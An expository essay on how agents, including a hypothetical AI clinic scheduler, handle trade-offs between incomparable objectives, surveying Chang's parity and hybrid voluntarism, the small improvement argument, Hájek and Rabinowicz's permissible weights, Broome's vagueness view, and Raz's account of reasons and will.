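# How AI agents should settle trade-offs between incomparable objectives

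## What it means for two options to be incomparable

An agent with more than one objective sometimes faces two options where neither is better overall, but they are not equally good. Philosophers call this a hard choice and disagree about what an agent can do about it. Some hold that the agent can commit to something that one option offers and so give itself a reason to take that option. Others hold that no reasons remain to decide between the options, so the agent can only pick one. For most of its history the dispute concerned people, but it now also applies to AI agents, meaning software that selects and carries out actions in pursuit of objectives with little human supervision. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Kangyu Wang, 2025) lists some objectives that such agents have to pursue together: safety and efficiency in self-driving cars, cost-effectiveness and risk in healthcare, and returns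 and risk in finance.

The vocabulary is much older than computing. The Pythagoreans of the sixth century BC believed that whole numbers and their ratios could explain everything, but they discovered that no such ratio relates the side of a square to its diagonal, which makes the two lengths incommensurable. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) traces the modern ethical use of the word to a 1958 lecture by Isaiah Berlin, who suggested that different types of liberty might clash as incommensurable values. In 1986 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz shifted the discussion from abstract values to pairs of valuable options, and most later work follows him.

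### A clinic with two objectives

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to schedule appointments and gives it two objectives: to treat many patients and to give all groups of patients equal access. Two plans remain, scored on each objective so that higher is better. Plan A scores 8 for patients treated and 3 for equal access, and Plan B scores 4 and 6.

Plan A ranks first on patients treated and plan B ranks first on access, but these rankings don't show which lead matters more. A common approach is to combine the scores into one number with a weighted sum, which engineers call scalarisation. With equal weights, plan A scores 5.5 and plan B scores 5.0, so plan A wins. But if plan B's access score is relabelled from 6 to 9, plan B scores 6.5 and wins, even though the ranking on access is the same and nobody has learned anything new about either plan. The first result depended on the size of the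 gap between 3 and 6, and a ranking contains no information about the size of gaps. Anyone defending a weighted sum therefore has to justify the scale as well as the weights.

Many AI agents have a scale and weights built in through a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a single number that the agent tries to maximize. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a reward function satisfies what decision theorists call completeness, which means that for every pair of options, either one is better than (or preferred to) the other or the two are equal. Preferences are incomplete when some pairs are neither ranked nor tied. If plans A and B really are such a pair, no single reward function represents them correctly.

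### Incommensurable, incomparable, on a par

Authors use terms such as "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in different senses. In an encyclopedia entry, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) finds "a jumble of loosely related ideas" under the word "incommensurable" alone. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, adopts a narrow definition, on which two options are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement. Such options can still be comparable, and the choice between them can be easy. No unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, but the achievement plainly contributes more.

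Two options are incomparable, in the neutral sense, when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. This definition leaves open why the usual comparisons fail. Raz and Wang call this condition "incommensurable", and Chang uses "incomparable" for a stronger condition, so readers need to check how each author uses these terms.

Chang believes that many incomparable options stand in a positive relation to each other, which she calls being on a par. She analyses comparisons by asking how large the difference in value between two things is and which of them it favours. The difference in tastiness between lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud has a size, and it favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. The difference between the sorbet and a slice of apple pie has a size, since one is tart and cool and the other sweet and warm, but it favours neither.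 Two things are on a par when they differ in this last way. Chang's rough sufficient condition for parity is that the options are close in overall value and very different in kind. Parity is not transitive. If plan A is on a par with plan B, and plan B is on a par with a slightly better version of plan A, the two versions of plan A are still not on a par with each other, because one is better.

Options are strictly incomparable when no comparison of any kind holds between them, parity included. Chang argues that apparent cases of this are usually cases of parity, and Andersson and Hsieh (2025) explain her argument using artists as the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. In the clinic example, suppose plan A's score for patients treated is lowered in small steps until it falls below 4. Plan B is then better on both objectives, so the two plans are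 comparable. Now suppose the score is raised back to its original level in the same small steps. Chang finds it implausible that one small change along one dimension could make a comparable pair incomparable, so she concludes that the original plan A must also be comparable with plan B. Several philosophers have objected. The argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't one, and Luke Elson has argued that vagueness in the ordinary comparisons produces the appearance of parity.

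All of these relations hold with respect to something, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Plan A is better than plan B with respect to the number of patients treated and worse with respect to access, but it remains open which is better as a schedule for the clinic. The claim that two plans are incomparable has no definite meaning unless it specifies a covering consideration.

Incomparability is also a relation between options, not objectives, as Wang insists. His example is a shopper who compares 3 apples and 4 oranges with 1 apple and 7 oranges. Apples and oranges differ in kind whatever the shopper thinks, but the two baskets are incomparable exactly when the shopper neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. The clinic example shows the same thing. Suppose plan C scores 2 for patients treated and 3.1 for access. It is slightly better than plan A on access but much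 worse on patients treated, so any sensible manager would readily rank plan A above it, even though the objectives are the same two that made the choice between A and B hard.

### The small improvement test

How could anyone tell that two options are incomparable and not just equally good? In both cases the agent finds neither option better. The standard answer is to improve one option slightly and look again. Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed another in 1974, all of them writing about preferences; Raz and others then applied it to value. In Chang's formulation, with plan A+ standing for plan A after its score for patients treated has risen from 8 to 8.1, the argument has these steps:

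1. Plan A is neither better nor worse than plan B as a schedule for the clinic.
2. Plan A+ is better than plan A.
3. Plan A+ is not better than plan B.
4. Plans A and B are therefore not equally good.
5. Plan A is therefore not better than plan B, not worse, and not equally good.

The first three lines are judgments about the case. The fourth follows from them and the principle that if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. Suppose that A and B were equally good. Then B could replace A in line 2, and plan A+ would be better than plan B, which contradicts line 3. Two bags of flour that balance exactly on a pair of scales fit the principle, since adding a pinch to one bag tips the beam. In a hard choice, a small improvement to one option may not make it better than the other.

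The improvement has to be definite. If someone doubts that 8.1 is really better than 8, Chang would advise making the improvement bigger until the doubt goes, and then asking whether line 3 still holds. Line 3 will fail if the improvement is large enough, because a plan that treated vastly more patients would beat plan B. The test needs only some improvement that is clear but not large enough to beat plan B.

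### Permissible weights

The test relies on judgments that someone is willing to make, and it does not explain them. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer an explanation in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. They start from the idea that the better of two things is the one people ought to prefer. But there is often more than one acceptable way to order a set of options, because several criteria matter and there is no fixed exchange rate between them. Each acceptable set of weights produces one permissible preference ordering. Plan A is better than plan B if every permissible ordering puts A above B. The plans are equally good if every permissible ordering ties them. They are incomparable if it is permissible to prefer A and permissible to prefer B.

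Let the permissible weights on patients treated run from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remainder going to equal access. The totals at the two ends and in the middle are these:

| Weight on patients treated | Plan A | Plan A+ | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.04 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.55 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.06 | 4.8 |

Plan B ranks higher at a weight of 0.4 and plan A ranks higher at 0.6, so either preference is permissible. Plan A+ ranks above plan A at every weight in the range but still ranks below plan B at 0.4, so all the premises of the test are true. An improvement that raised plan A's score for patients treated to 8.5 would tie it with plan B at a weight of 0.4, and a larger one would put it above plan B at every weight in the range, making it the better plan. With a wider range of permissible weights, larger improvements would still pass the test. If only one weight were permissible,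 one plan would be better or the two would tie.

Hájek and Rabinowicz add that comparability comes in degrees. Plan A scores higher than plan B when the weight on patients treated is above three-sevenths, or about 0.43. If every weight in the range counts the same, plan A leads over six-sevenths of the range. On their account, plan A is still at most "almost better", because a manager who puts a weight of 0.41 on patients treated and prefers plan B makes no mistake.

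The distinction matters to an agent that makes many choices in a row, because "almost better" is not transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz give an example with four options and three permissible orderings, which are, from best to worst, 3-2-1-4, 2-1-4-3 and 1-4-3-2. Two of the three rank option 2 above option 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3. An agent that accepted every exchange supported by a majority of the orderings would go from option 1 to 2, then to 3, then to 4, even though all three orderings rank option 4 below option 1.

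The model also allows for strict incomparability, where every permissible ordering does not rank the two options against each other. Hájek and Rabinowicz think this clearly happens between things of different categories, such as a person and a state of affairs, but are less sure that it happens within one category. The two clinic schedules belong to the same category, and on the numbers above they are on a par, as Rabinowicz uses the term elsewhere, because either preference is permissible.

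The model does not supply the range of reasonable weights. Before doing the arithmetic, someone has to make a judgment about medicine and fairness to decide that 0.4 is reasonable and 0.3 is not. The model was built for a puzzle about the value of populations of different sizes, and Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, object that it solves the puzzle only with serious drawbacks. Their objection concerns that application, so the simpler idea that options are incomparable when permissible preferences between them diverge can survive it.

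### Ignorance and vagueness as rival explanations

Not everyone accepts that the usual comparisons really fail. Another possibility is that one of them holds but nobody knows which. There may be a single correct weight on patients treated, say 0.47, that makes plan A better. Line 1 of the small improvement argument would then be false, and people would accept it only because they don't know the correct weight. The clinic might not know that weight even if it knew exactly how many patients each plan would treat and whom it would leave out.

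Chang makes two replies. The first is that in some hard choices the chooser has authority over the answer. Whether sorbet or pie tastes better to a person right now is up to that person's own judgment, within a margin of error. The person may well find that neither tastes better and that adding a dollop of cream to the pie does not change this, which leaves nothing for them to be ignorant of. Chang also gives a weightier case, in which a patient must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. The patient can judge that neither is less painful and that they are not equally painful. The second reply is that people need practical certainty, not knowledge, to make decisions. Someone can be certain enough of having switched off the kitchen lights to keep walking to work, though the same confidence would not be enough if the question were whether a baby is still in the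 car. In the same way, someone can be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal.

The reply from authority is of limited use in the clinic case, because the relative importance of access and throughput doesn't depend on the scheduler's taste. There we have to rely on the reply from practical certainty, and a defender of the ignorance view can answer that a hidden fact about the weights would undermine confidence in line 1. Wang calls the ignorance view a minority position and sets it aside without arguing against it.

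The other alternative is vagueness. Its best-known defender is John Broome, in "Incommensurateness Is Vagueness", a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume. Broome compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, colours near the purple end are definitely not, and the borderline colours in between have no definite answer. He treats a vague term as a set of precise terms, called its sharpenings, and counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. In the clinic example, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is one sharpening of "better schedule". Some sharpenings make plan A better and some make plan B better, so neither is definitely better. But on each sharpening, one of the three ordinary relations holds, so no fourth relation is needed.

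Broome interprets the same sums differently from Hájek and Rabinowicz. They hold that it is false that plan A is better than plan B, while he holds that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Hájek and Rabinowicz concede that a vagueness account could copy the structure of their own and that they cannot conclusively decide between the two. They prefer theirs because they think people really are allowed to weigh the criteria differently within limits, which is not a claim about the meaning of a word.

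Broome argues that if a comparison has vague borderline cases, it cannot also have cases where two things are definitely incomparable. Suppose that between the colours definitely redder than the orange and those definitely less red, there were a zone of colours that are definitely neither redder than the orange, less red, nor equally red. At the upper edge of this zone would be a colour that is a borderline case of being redder than the orange, while the orange is definitely not redder than it. Broome thinks this asymmetry should be enough to make the colour definitely redder, in which case it was never borderline. He calls this the collapsing principle, and if it is correct, the zone cannot exist.

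The principle has exceptions, as Broome now accepts. In Elson's counterexample, a traveller wants only to visit a large country and does not care how large. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. France would be definitely better only if it were definitely large, and it is not. Broome replies that the example is contrived and that the principle may well hold in common cases. He also argues that vagueness easily explains why colours in the middle zone get steadily redder towards the red end, since more and more sharpenings count them as redder. This argument has less force against Hájek and Rabinowicz, who obtain a similar gradation from the share of permissible orderings. Rabinowicz,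 in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness excludes incomparability and shows how a single model can contain both. In the clinic example, it may be vague whether 0.39 is a permissible weight but clear that 0.4 and 0.6 are.

Chang objects that vagueness in language cannot explain a hard choice, because people who agonise over a career are not agonising over a word. She adds that if there were no determinate answer of any kind, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, which does not fit how substantive such choices are. This second objection persuades only those who already think that arbitrary settlement is out of place. In support of the vagueness view, Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness. On the vague reading, line 3 is true at a weight of 0.4 and false at 0.6. Someone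 who hesitates to call plan A+ better than plan B may mean only that it is not definitely better, and the conclusion does not follow from that. The test is good evidence that two options are not plainly equal, but it does not establish by itself whether incomparability or vagueness is the right explanation.

### Picking and resolving

Whatever the explanation, the clinic needs a schedule by Monday. An agent can get one in two quite different ways.

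Picking is selecting an option without a reason to choose it over the others, as a shopper does when taking one of several identical tins. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser introduced the notion in 1977 for options that are equally good. As Chang presents their view, a rational agent picks because the reasons do not determine which option to choose. Chang uses the word only when the agent has concluded that the options are equal, and she calls the arbitrary selection of one of two strictly incomparable options plumping. Someone who plumps has reached no conclusion about how the options compare and, in her view, is not exercising reason at all. Both count as picking in the wider sense defined above, and so would an agent's use of a random number to choose between plans A and B.

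Resolving is moving from no preference to a preference by deliberation, without new information. Suppose a survey shows that plan A would leave out far more people than the clinic had thought, and the manager then prefers plan B. Her preference came from new information, so the case doesn't show whether she could have resolved the choice. If the forecasts stay the same and she comes to prefer plan B by thinking about what the clinic is for, she has resolved it. Wang holds that people can often do this, and notes that Chang agrees. It can be hard for an observer to tell whether the manager resolved the choice, because she would post the same schedule whether she preferred it from the start, tossed a coin, or deliberated her way to it.

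Whether it is appropriate to toss a coin or to keep deliberating seems to depend on the stakes. Wang contrasts the choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, with the choice of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's, who had to decide during the war whether to join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Tossing a coin is entirely appropriate for the holiday but seems unfitting for the student's decision, and most people would expect him to go on deliberating. The clinic's choice falls somewhere between the two, probably nearer to the student's, since some patients will go without treatment under either plan and may want to know why.

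Those patients have some ground for complaint if the manager, or the agent, can give them only a random number as an explanation. If she gives them a reason instead, it is fair to ask where it came from, since we have assumed that her original reasons favoured neither plan. This raises the questions of whether choosing can create a new reason and, if somebody has to choose, whether an AI may do it.

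## The argument that an agent can create a reason by committing

Ruth Chang holds that an agent whose reasons favour neither of two options can create a reason by committing to something one of the options offers. *Hard Choices* states the view briefly, but most of the argument for it appears in earlier papers, which begin with a question about reasons in general.

### Where reasons get their force

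Suppose plan B gives every group of patients the same chance of an appointment, and this counts in its favour. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), Chang calls what makes such a fact a reason its source, and separates the question of source from the questions of which facts are reasons and what kind of force a reason has. Externalists say that equal access is a reason because of some fact outside the agent, such as the value of fairness, or that nothing further explains why it is a reason. Internalists say that it is a reason because it serves something the agent wants. Voluntarists say that an act of will makes it a reason. Voluntarism began as a view about God, whose command might make an animal's hooves a reason not to eat it, and later philosophers replaced God's will with the human will.

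Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, finds a serious problem in each account. Her case against externalism concerns Jane, who has to choose between painting and Wall Street when reasonable people disagree about which she has more reason to do. An externalist who tells Jane she has more reason to choose Wall Street may eventually have to say that this is just how things are, and Chang thinks this is where Jane most needs an explanation. Internalism implies that someone with sufficiently strange desires could have most reason to seek agony for its own sake, an objection Chang takes from Derek Parfit. Voluntarism seems to let people create reasons for anything by willing them. If voluntarists reply that a rational will has to obey certain requirements, we can ask what reason anyone has to obey them, and answering with further requirements starts a regress.

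Chang's own view, hybrid voluntarism, is that reasons come from two sources. Given reasons hold independently of the agent's will, while will-based reasons hold because the agent has willed some consideration to be a reason. Given reasons come first, and an agent can create will-based ones only when the given reasons have "run out", meaning they do not fully determine what to do. In 2009 she called the view "hierarchical voluntarism" because of this ordering.

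Desires count as given reasons, even though they are inside the agent, because the agent cannot create them at will. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, Chang (2021) adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. If someone offered you a million dollars for wanting to eat a saucer of mud for its own sake, you could not produce the desire by deciding to have it. You could want to eat the mud for the money, or you could pay a hypnotist to give you the desire, but neither would be forming the desire at will. Similarly, a clinic manager who discovers that she likes plan B has not created a reason to choose it.

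Chang changed her classification of Kant because of the same test. In 2013 she described his theory, on some interpretations, as the most developed defence of voluntarism. By 2021 she no longer counted Kantians as voluntarists, because they think a moral law determines what a rational agent must will, so the agent has no control over which reasons result. She also excludes existentialists, because they deny that there are any reasons an agent could create.

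### Two puzzles about deliberation

The 2009 paper supports the hybrid view with two puzzles. In the first, someone has to choose between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist. She has investigated both careers, vividly imagined herself in each, gone over the considerations repeatedly and asked people whose judgment she respects. She is now practically certain that her reasons have run out. It would seem wrong for her to pick a career as she might pick a can of soup, and many sensible people in her position would go on deliberating, sometimes concluding that they have most reason to become trapeze artists. The puzzle is how it can be right for her to continue, since it is normally irrational to reopen a question once one is practically certain of the answer.

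A diner choosing between chicken pot pie and roast squab is also practically certain that her reasons have run out, but it is fine for her to pick, and more deliberation would be odd. Chang argues that the greater importance of careers does not explain this difference, because importance does not change how the reasons for the two options relate. If importance bore on the merits of either career, the person would already have taken it into account.

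Chang's solution is that deliberation can have two stages. In the first, the person weighs her given reasons. If these don't settle the choice, she can create a new reason by taking some consideration as a reason. Together with her given reasons, it may give her most reason to choose one of the careers. The consideration might be the thrill of performing under the big top. It might also be something that was previously irrelevant to the choice, such as her cousin's whim, her secret delight in wearing sequins or the profits of trapeze-rope manufacturers in Korea. The new reason may still be too weak to settle the choice.

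On this account, she wills a reason for the circus. Simply willing the circus would not help her, because it would either leave her reasons as they were or count the considerations in its favour twice. Willing an option also does not always strengthen the case for it. If someone has to betray a friend or let a stranger suffer, willing the stranger's suffering may make that option worse.

Chang's own proposal can also be accused of counting the same consideration twice, because the person already weighed the thrill of the trapeze in the first stage. Chang answers that one consideration can supply two reasons if those reasons have different sources, as one apple can exert both gravitational and electromagnetic force on another object. The analogy shows that the proposal is consistent but does little to show that it is true, because a critic who doubts that the will is a source of reasons will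 also doubt that the thrill supplies a second reason.

The second puzzle concerns what Chang calls a rational identity, which is roughly the set of reasons that determine what a person has most reason to do in all her actual and possible choices. It is different from her character or her picture of herself. One person may have most reason to spend weekends at wild parties and another to spend them reading at home, and both seem to have had some part in making this so. The puzzle is how they could have, since a rational agent has to follow her reasons. If her reasons favour one option, taking it does nothing to shape her rational identity. If they favour neither and she picks one, she does change her later reasons. Having picked *y* over *x*, for example, she should arguably not swap *y* for a slightly worse version of *x*, because she could have had *x* itself at the start. But her new reasons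 then depend on an arbitrary pick, like a coin toss, and Chang doesn't regard that as making oneself into anyone in particular.

If she creates a reason, by contrast, what she has most reason to do depends partly on her agency. Chang imagines two people with the same given reasons, one of whom takes the sighting of a rare steam train as a reason and the other a rare stamp. She also imagines two poor mothers who each have sufficient reason to keep an only child or to give him up to a loving, wealthy family. One takes the importance she attaches to the child as a reason to keep him, and the other takes the life he would have with the family as a reason to give him up. Neither mother has made a mistake. This also explains the difference between careers and dinners, since for most people a career is part of who they are and a dinner is not, though a world-class chef might be an exception. Chang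 adds that institutions such as courts can create reasons in the same way, so a clinic might too.

Both puzzles depend on intuitions that a sceptic can question. The would-be trapeze artist may be uncertain and only double-checking her assessment, or there may be nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose a career once the reasons have run out. Chang claims only that hybrid voluntarism is an attractive solution to both puzzles at once, so how much the puzzles support it depends on how well rival solutions work.

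### Why parity leaves room for rational choice

Chang thinks that a hard choice leaves room for a new reason because the options are on a par. Her two questions about a difference in value, which option it favours (its bias) and how large it is (its magnitude), yield four possible relations, because a difference that favours one option must have some size:

| Relation | Does the difference favour an option? | Is its size above zero? |
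|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Yes, A | Yes |
| A is worse than B | Yes, B | Yes |
| A and B are equally good | No | No |
| A and B are on a par | No | Yes |

The table omits strict incomparability because there is no difference to describe between strictly incomparable things. Comparing them gives no result, not even a difference of zero.

According to Chang, a difference between two options can have a size and still favour neither, because values have qualities as well as quantities. A thimbleful of sorbet is less pleasurable overall than a generous slice of pie, even though the two pleasures differ in kind. A proper bowl of sorbet is close to the pie in overall pleasure but still differs from it in kind. Two student essays may be on a par in the same way when both deserve a B, one for being original but poorly developed and the other for being a solid summary of the course. But one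 B essay can still be better than another. Chang concedes that her test needs more detail before it can be applied to every case, which matters to anyone who hopes to write it into a scheduling program.

Parity also undermines a relaxed form of the Pareto principle, which says that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and not worse in any other. An option that is "not worse" in some respect may be on a par in that respect. Chang says that if law pays more than another career and is on a par with it in every other respect, law is not necessarily the better career.

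Chang gives three arguments against the view that choices are hard because their options are strictly incomparable. All three assume that people can make hard choices rationally. The first is that people sometimes conclude, apparently with good reason, that they have most reason to take one of the options. If the options were strictly incomparable, this conclusion would need further support. If that support came from a consideration the person had already weighed, it would be counted twice. If it came from a previously irrelevant consideration, the choice would become a different one, in which the options were comparable. A critic could raise the same dilemma about will-based reasons, which also arise after the first weighing. Chang would have to rely on her reply about the apple and say that the reason is new because its source is new.

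The second argument pairs each relation between options with a response. When one option is better, a rational agent chooses it, and when two are equally good, she picks one arbitrarily. When two are strictly incomparable, she can only plump for one, which Chang places outside reason. But choosing a career or a spouse is part of a rational agent's life, so Chang concludes that strict incomparability is a poor fit for such choices.

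The third argument concerns the principle that it is rational to choose any option that is not worse than the alternative, which may seem to allow rational choice between strictly incomparable options. Chang replies that "not worse" can mean either that the options were compared and this one did not come out worse, or that there was no comparison. For example, a runner who did not enter a race did not finish behind anybody, but we can't infer anything about her speed from that. Chang thinks that being "not worse" makes a choice rational only in the first sense.

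Someone who rejects the shared assumption can accept most of this and draw a different conclusion. Existentialists, for example, could agree that plumping lies outside reason and say that people choose careers this way.

Chang's papers differ slightly on when reasons run out. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, lists two situations. In the first, which she calls equipoise, the agent has neither more, less nor equal reason to take one option, because the options are incomparable or on a par. She adds in a note that there are good reasons to think an agent can create a reason in equipoise only when the options are on a par. In the second, the reasons favour one option, but it is indeterminate by how much. Equally good options fit neither situation, so a shopper facing identical tins can only pick one arbitrarily. *Hard Choices* mentions only parity.

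### Commitment as a ground and not a trigger

Chang's main example of commitment involves Harry, a barista who needs a kidney. A customer who chats with him every morning has no special reason to give him one of hers, but she may have such a reason if she has committed herself to him as a partner. Whatever a commitment is, it must explain this difference. It must also be something that a person can decide to make, that can begin at one moment and last for years, and that can be rational without being rationally required.

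Chang argues that commitment is not any familiar mental state. People cannot decide to believe that a relationship is special, and two people with the same evidence should believe the same thing even if only one of them commits. Desires are not up to us either, and a man with no desire to exercise may still be committed to his morning calisthenics. Endorsing one's own desires is directed at oneself, which would make commitment narcissistic. Intentions do not create reasons, since someone who intends to cut off his thumb at noon has no reason to do it. Chang thinks a policy of treating Harry's needs as reasons is a kind of pretence, though it looks more promising than the other candidates. If his needs are not reasons, a clear-sighted agent would not treat them as such, and if they are, the policy does not explain why.

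She concludes that to commit is to will some consideration to be a reason. This resembles stipulating the meaning of a word. A teacher who wants a short term for papers that are clearly written, interesting and insightful can make "glig" mean this, for her, by stipulating it. Similarly, willing Harry's need to be a reason can make it a reason, but only for the person who wills it. In the clinic, a manager who committed to equal access would have a reason for plan B that her patients need not share. Commitment has logical limits. The fact that someone is wearing red shoes does not normally count in favour of donating a kidney, so an agent cannot will it to be a reason to donate.

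Most philosophers give acts of will a more modest role. They think that an act can trigger a reason by satisfying the condition of some principle that already holds. Anyone who punches a person in the nose has a reason to make amends, but the punch is not the source of that reason. The principle is. Chang argues that commitment can't work like this:

1. To commit is to will that something be a reason.
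2. Willing something to be a reason presupposes that the willing can make it one, just as stipulating a meaning presupposes that the stipulation can confer it.
3. Suppose that a commitment only triggers a reason. There must then be a principle on which anyone who wills Harry's need to be a reason has a reason to help him, where the reason comes from the principle and not from the willing.
4. Such a principle would give people a reason that they cannot create on condition that they do something which presupposes that they can create it. No plausible principle has this form, and an ideally rational agent who understood it could not follow it.
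5. If commitments change people's reasons, they therefore do so as the ground of those reasons: the commitment is what makes the consideration a reason.

The conclusion is conditional, so a critic can accept the whole argument and still deny that commitments by themselves change anyone's reasons. Perhaps reasons change because of how people act after committing, for instance by letting Harry rely on them. Chang agrees that this happens and that it produces given reasons, but she says these effects are contingent, because someone can commit to Brad Pitt while alone in her living room. Such cases best test whether a commitment alone can create a reason, since nothing else has changed, and it is not obvious that the person in the living room has gained a reason to do anything.

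Everyone accepts that people can give private meanings to new words like "glig", but the analogy doesn't settle whether they can also create reasons by committing, which is the point in dispute.

A promise, unlike a commitment, depends on another person. It needs what Chang calls uptake, meaning that the other person is aware of it and usually comes to rely on it. It then triggers a given reason, such as the reason not to disappoint a reasonable expectation. Chang illustrates the difference with a stock film plot in which Jill will not commit to Jack until he has resolved, by himself, that she is the one. Without that resolution, his promise to love and cherish her would ring hollow, although he would be just as obliged to keep it. A promise to meet her for lunch would not require him to have resolved anything of the kind.

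Commitment also differs from what decision theorists call resolute choice, in which an agent follows a plan that takes account of its past choices and binds its future ones. Resolute choice can protect an agent from a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Chang says commitments need not depend on the past and do not bind the future. Someone can commit to building a life with George, who was only a casual fling, and undo the commitment a moment later by ceasing to stand behind his interests. Leaving can still be hard because of what the person did after committing, such as marrying him.

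Commitment therefore offers little protection to an agent that makes many choices in a row. If the manager commits to equal access on Monday and withdraws the commitment on Tuesday, the commitment itself gives no grounds for faulting her. Chang suggests elsewhere that constantly changing what one wills may be incompatible with being a unified agent, but this would rule out only extreme cases.

### Committing and drifting

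Instead of committing, an agent facing a hard choice can drift, which means choosing an option intentionally without putting itself behind any feature of it. Someone may drift into law to keep her parents happy, or because it looks like the easiest or safest career. Chang counts drifting as rational because, when the given reasons are on a par, choosing either option does not go against them. Two clinics with identical forecasts could both adopt plan A, one because its manager has committed to treating as many patients as possible and the other because plan A resembles last year's schedule. Both would have chosen rationally, but only the first would have made treating many patients a will-based reason.

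This is hard to reconcile with Chang's claim, in the same paper, that it would be intrinsically irrational to choose between two such careers by tossing a coin. Neither the coin-tosser nor the drifter acts against her given reasons, so they must differ in some other way, which the paper does not specify. Perhaps the drifter, unlike the coin-tosser, responds to a feature of the option, such as its safety, even if she doesn't stand behind it.

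Agents may also be wrong about whether they have committed, because willing need not be conscious. Jane, in Chang's example, sees herself as a free spirit and thinks she has most reason to paint, but she has long put her will behind financial security. On the hybrid view, she may have most reason to become a banker without realising it. This gives Chang the explanation she thinks externalists lack, since Jane's own will is part of what makes banking the career she has most reason to choose. Commitment is also hard to verify, because even a sincere report of what one stands for can be false.

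According to Chang, nothing guides an agent in deciding which consideration to will. An agent can have given reasons to create a reason instead of tossing a coin, for instance because it is good to have some control over what one has most reason to do. Other people can also judge afterwards that a different commitment would have been better. But willing one consideration rather than another is something that rational agents simply do, and she thinks that asking for a reason misunderstands the activity. This is how she stops the regress that troubles other voluntarists.

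It also limits what the manager can tell the patients who lose out. She can say that she chose plan B for the sake of equal access, which she couldn't say if she had flipped a coin. But if they ask why she committed to equal access rather than to the number of patients treated, she has no further reason to give.

### The Mafioso objection

If willing can create reasons, a Mafioso could apparently give himself a reason to kill his rival just by willing it. Samuel Clarke raised an objection of this kind against Thomas Hobbes, and G. A. Cohen later used the Mafioso example against the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Many philosophers regard the objection as fatal to voluntarism.

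Chang begins her reply by asking what is wrong with arbitrary reasons. She imagines a world in which the only practical reasons concern how to tie one's shoelaces, and those reasons have run out. Someone takes the efficiency of the single loop as a reason to use it, although he could just as well have taken the symmetry of the double loop as a reason to use that. His choice of reason is arbitrary, but it is hard to see anything wrong with it. She infers that the trouble with the Mafioso case is the conclusion that he would be justified in killing. Hybrid voluntarism avoids that conclusion because the Mafioso has decisive given reasons not to kill. Since his given reasons have not run out, Chang held in 2009 that he cannot create any reason to kill.

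By 2013 Chang had weakened the reply. Once she allowed that agents can create reasons when their given reasons favour one option by an indeterminate amount, she could no longer say that the Mafioso creates no reason. She now accepts that he may have more reason to harm his rival than if he had not willed it. But he cannot reverse the balance, because when the given reasons favour one option, will-based reasons never change which option is favoured. Chang finds this acceptable because it is easy to have some reason to do a thing.

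Chang's example of an oncologist shows how the revised rule works. The oncologist is close to developing a cancer vaccine, but the anaesthetic for donating a kidney would make her lose the creativity she needs. She has most reason to keep her kidneys, though it is indeterminate by how much. Committing to Harry would weaken the case for keeping them, but she would still have most reason to do so. The commitment could make donating the thing to do only if her given reasons were on a par.

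On this reply, an agent's commitment cannot justify an option that its given reasons rule out. For example, a manager's commitment to equal access would not justify a schedule that was slightly fairer than plan A but left most patients untreated, because the manager's given reasons already rule it out.

How much protection this provides depends on what grounds the given reasons. Chang prefers to ground them in normative facts. If they rested on desires instead, a Mafioso who wanted his rival dead above all else might have no given reason to spare him, and the constraint would then not rule out the killing. The reply therefore assumes that some reasons against killing hold whatever the killer wants or wills.

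It also assumes that given reasons leave something open. Chang acknowledges that if standard models of expected utility were literally true of value, so that every difference between options had a precise measure, hybrid voluntarism would never apply. The same would be true for an agent whose single reward number captured everything that mattered, because its given reasons would always either favour one option by an exact amount or tie. Chang thinks few values, if any, are like this.

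The limit applies to the reasons an agent actually has, not those it believes it has. A Mafioso who wrongly believes that his reasons have run out gains no justification by committing, but nothing in the theory prevents him from acting on the mistake. An agent that relied on commitment would first have to distinguish hard choices from those its given reasons had already settled.

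## Objections to created reasons, and rival accounts of what choosing does

Chang and most of her critics accept that an agent's reasons may favour neither of two options, and that the agent may then choose either one. They disagree about whether the agent needs another reason at that point, and whether an act of will could supply one.

### Raz on reasons and the will

Joseph Raz thinks reasons leave several options open most of the time. As Bridges explains in *Beyond Rationalism* (2023), Raz calls this "the basic belief" and uses it against a rationalist picture of action, in which people typically do whatever they think they have the strongest reason to do. Raz contrasts the rationalist picture with a classical conception, in which reasons make options eligible and the will chooses among them. In *Incommensurability and agency* (1999), he concludes that reasons alone cannot explain what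 people want.

In the clinic, plan A is eligible because of the number of patients it treats, and plan B because it gives equal access. A manager who posts plan A acts for a good reason. Her reasons do not explain why she posted plan A rather than plan B, but Raz sees no problem with this, because what she wanted explains it.

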